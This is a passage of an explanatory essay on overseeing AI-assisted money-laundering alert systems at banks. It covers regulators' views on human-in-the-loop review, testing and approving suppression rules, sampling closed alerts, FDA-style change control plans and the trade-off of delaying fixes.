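Some regulators doubt that checking each output would fill this gap. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, said that human oversight of individual outputs was inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026).

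Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, later made a similar point about AI agents that shop and trade. In a speech covered by Computer Weekly, she said that relying on a human in the loop for everything they do is "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that members of its advisory group had raised the same concern in February. By June, participants in one of the group's workshops were treating human review as one of several measures, alongside deliberate attempts to make the system fail and auditable records of decisions.

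In June the FSB consulted on 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, aimed at senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

Making a senior manager responsible for the process has a clear advantage over relying on analysts' signatures, because the manager can change the workload, the threshold or the vendor. It also makes it harder to use analysts as a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for failures they had little control over. But a manager can sign an annual statement as thoughtlessly as an analyst can close an alert, so the manager needs evidence of how many suspicious cases the process misses and how each change affected that number.

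### From feedback to a tested change

Suppose analysts have closed 40 alerts about cafés, and someone proposes a rule to suppress future ones. The analysts may have been hasty or followed the AI's own advice, so the closures don't prove that cafés are safe. The bank can use this feedback to identify possible changes without applying them automatically.

The analysts can propose the rule, but someone independent should approve it, because the analysts would benefit from a shorter queue and the engineers who wrote the rule would like to see it used. The approver can ask what the rule might hide, and needs the authority to reject it and some evidence beyond the 40 closures.

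A fixed test set can provide that evidence. The bank collects past cases that experts have examined independently, including known laundering through cafés, and never uses them to train or adjust the system. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same cases. With 50 laundering cases in the set, a change that hides 5% of such cases would hide at least one of them about 92% of the time. A change that hides 1% would hide none of the 50 about 60% of the time, so passing the test doesn't prove the rule is safe. The set also becomes less independent if engineers keep revising the rule until it passes.

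Parallel running tests the rule on current alerts. The old version still decides each alert, while the new version's decisions are only recorded. If the two disagree on 30 of the day's 1,000 alerts, an analyst can review those 30 in two and a half hours, at five minutes each. The review can uncover a new laundering method that the test set lacks, but not a case that both versions miss.

Once the rule is in use, the bank needs to record which versions of the model, its instructions and memory, the thresholds and the suppression rules affected each alert. Then, if an investigator finds that a café was laundering money, the bank can identify the other alerts that the rule suppressed.

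The bank also needs a way to return to the previous version of a rule, known as rollback. Restoring the old rule stops further damage, but it doesn't reopen the alerts that the new rule suppressed or remove the faulty decisions from the data that will train the next model. The bank has to find and correct both.

Suppression rules should also expire, because analysts can't report problems with alerts they never see. If the café rule expired after 90 days, somebody would have to check a sample of the suppressed alerts before renewing it.

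### Reviewing a sample of closed alerts

Testing before release can't catch everything, so the bank should keep checking closed alerts. In the 1,000-alert example, where two of the 900 alerts closed each day are missed cases, reviewing 90 closed alerts at random each day would find a missed case about every five days.

That is enough to estimate the usual error rate over time, but it is slow to reveal a new fault. Suppose the café rule raises the number of missed cases from two a day to six. Over four weeks, the daily sample should uncover about 12 missed cases instead of the usual four. If the bank investigated whenever it found nine or more, it would notice the fault about 85% of the time and have a false alarm in about 2% of normal four-week periods. By the end of the four weeks, the rule would have caused about 80 additional missed cases.

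The bank can get a faster warning by checking more of the alerts that a change affects. Suppose the rule accounts for 100 of the 900 closures each day, and all four additional missed cases are among those 100. An analyst who reviewed 60 of them and 30 of the other 800 each day would find, on average, nearly five of the additional cases in two days, for the same amount of work. The analyst still needs to review the other 30 because a change can have unexpected effects. The bank must also allow for the uneven sampling when it calculates its overall error rate.

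These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every suspicious case. The bank can test this assumption with seeded cases. As with other second reviews, the reviewer should not see the first decision before making their own.

### Approving future changes in advance

Medical-device makers face a similar problem, because an AI that reads scans may need regular updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a device before the maker can sell the new version. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets limits on future changes.

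The FDA's guidance for AI devices calls for a plan in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a maker might plan to retrain its software on images from a new scanner and state how accurate the new version must be. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release that update without another application. Using the software to diagnose a different disease would normally fall outside the plan.

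A bank could set similar limits on what analyst feedback may change.

| Change | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Updating recent closure rates | Automatic, but pause if daily closures rise by more than 5% |
| Sending more alerts to analysts | Quick approval if enough staff are available |
| Closing more alerts | Independent approval after the fixed test and parallel running |
| Suppressing a type of alert | The same, with an expiry date and extra sampling |
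| Adding a new model or source of data | Full review outside the plan |

This would suit a system like Sophos's AACT, which updates its counts within minutes, too quickly for anyone to approve every update. An independent person could instead approve limits on how far the counts may alter decisions.

The comparison is imperfect because the FDA is an outside authority that can refuse a plan, whereas a bank following SR 26-2 would mostly approve its own. Unlike tumours, launderers also change their methods to avoid detection, so a bank's limits could become outdated quickly and would need their own expiry date.

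### The cost of waiting

Every control delays good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose an error makes a bank's system miss one suspicious case a day, and engineers have a fix. If they tested it for four weeks, or 20 working days, the bank would miss 20 more cases in that time. If they released a faulty fix that hid four additional cases a day, the bank would miss 80 additional cases over the same period.

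If testing caught every faulty fix, four weeks of it would be worthwhile only if more than one fix in four was faulty. If five days of testing worked as well, the bank would miss five cases while it waited, and testing would be worthwhile if more than about one fix in 16 was faulty. Long testing can therefore do more harm than good when most fixes work. A bank should find out how many of its past changes caused problems before deciding how long to test new ones.

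Analysts will notice and complain if a fix wrongly sends them harmless alerts, but if it wrongly closes suspicious ones, probably nobody will notice until a sample or an investigation finds them. The bank can therefore send alerts that match a known error straight to analysts while it tests a permanent fix, rather than leave the error uncorrected. If this adds 50 alerts a day at five minutes each, it takes just over four hours of analyst time a day.
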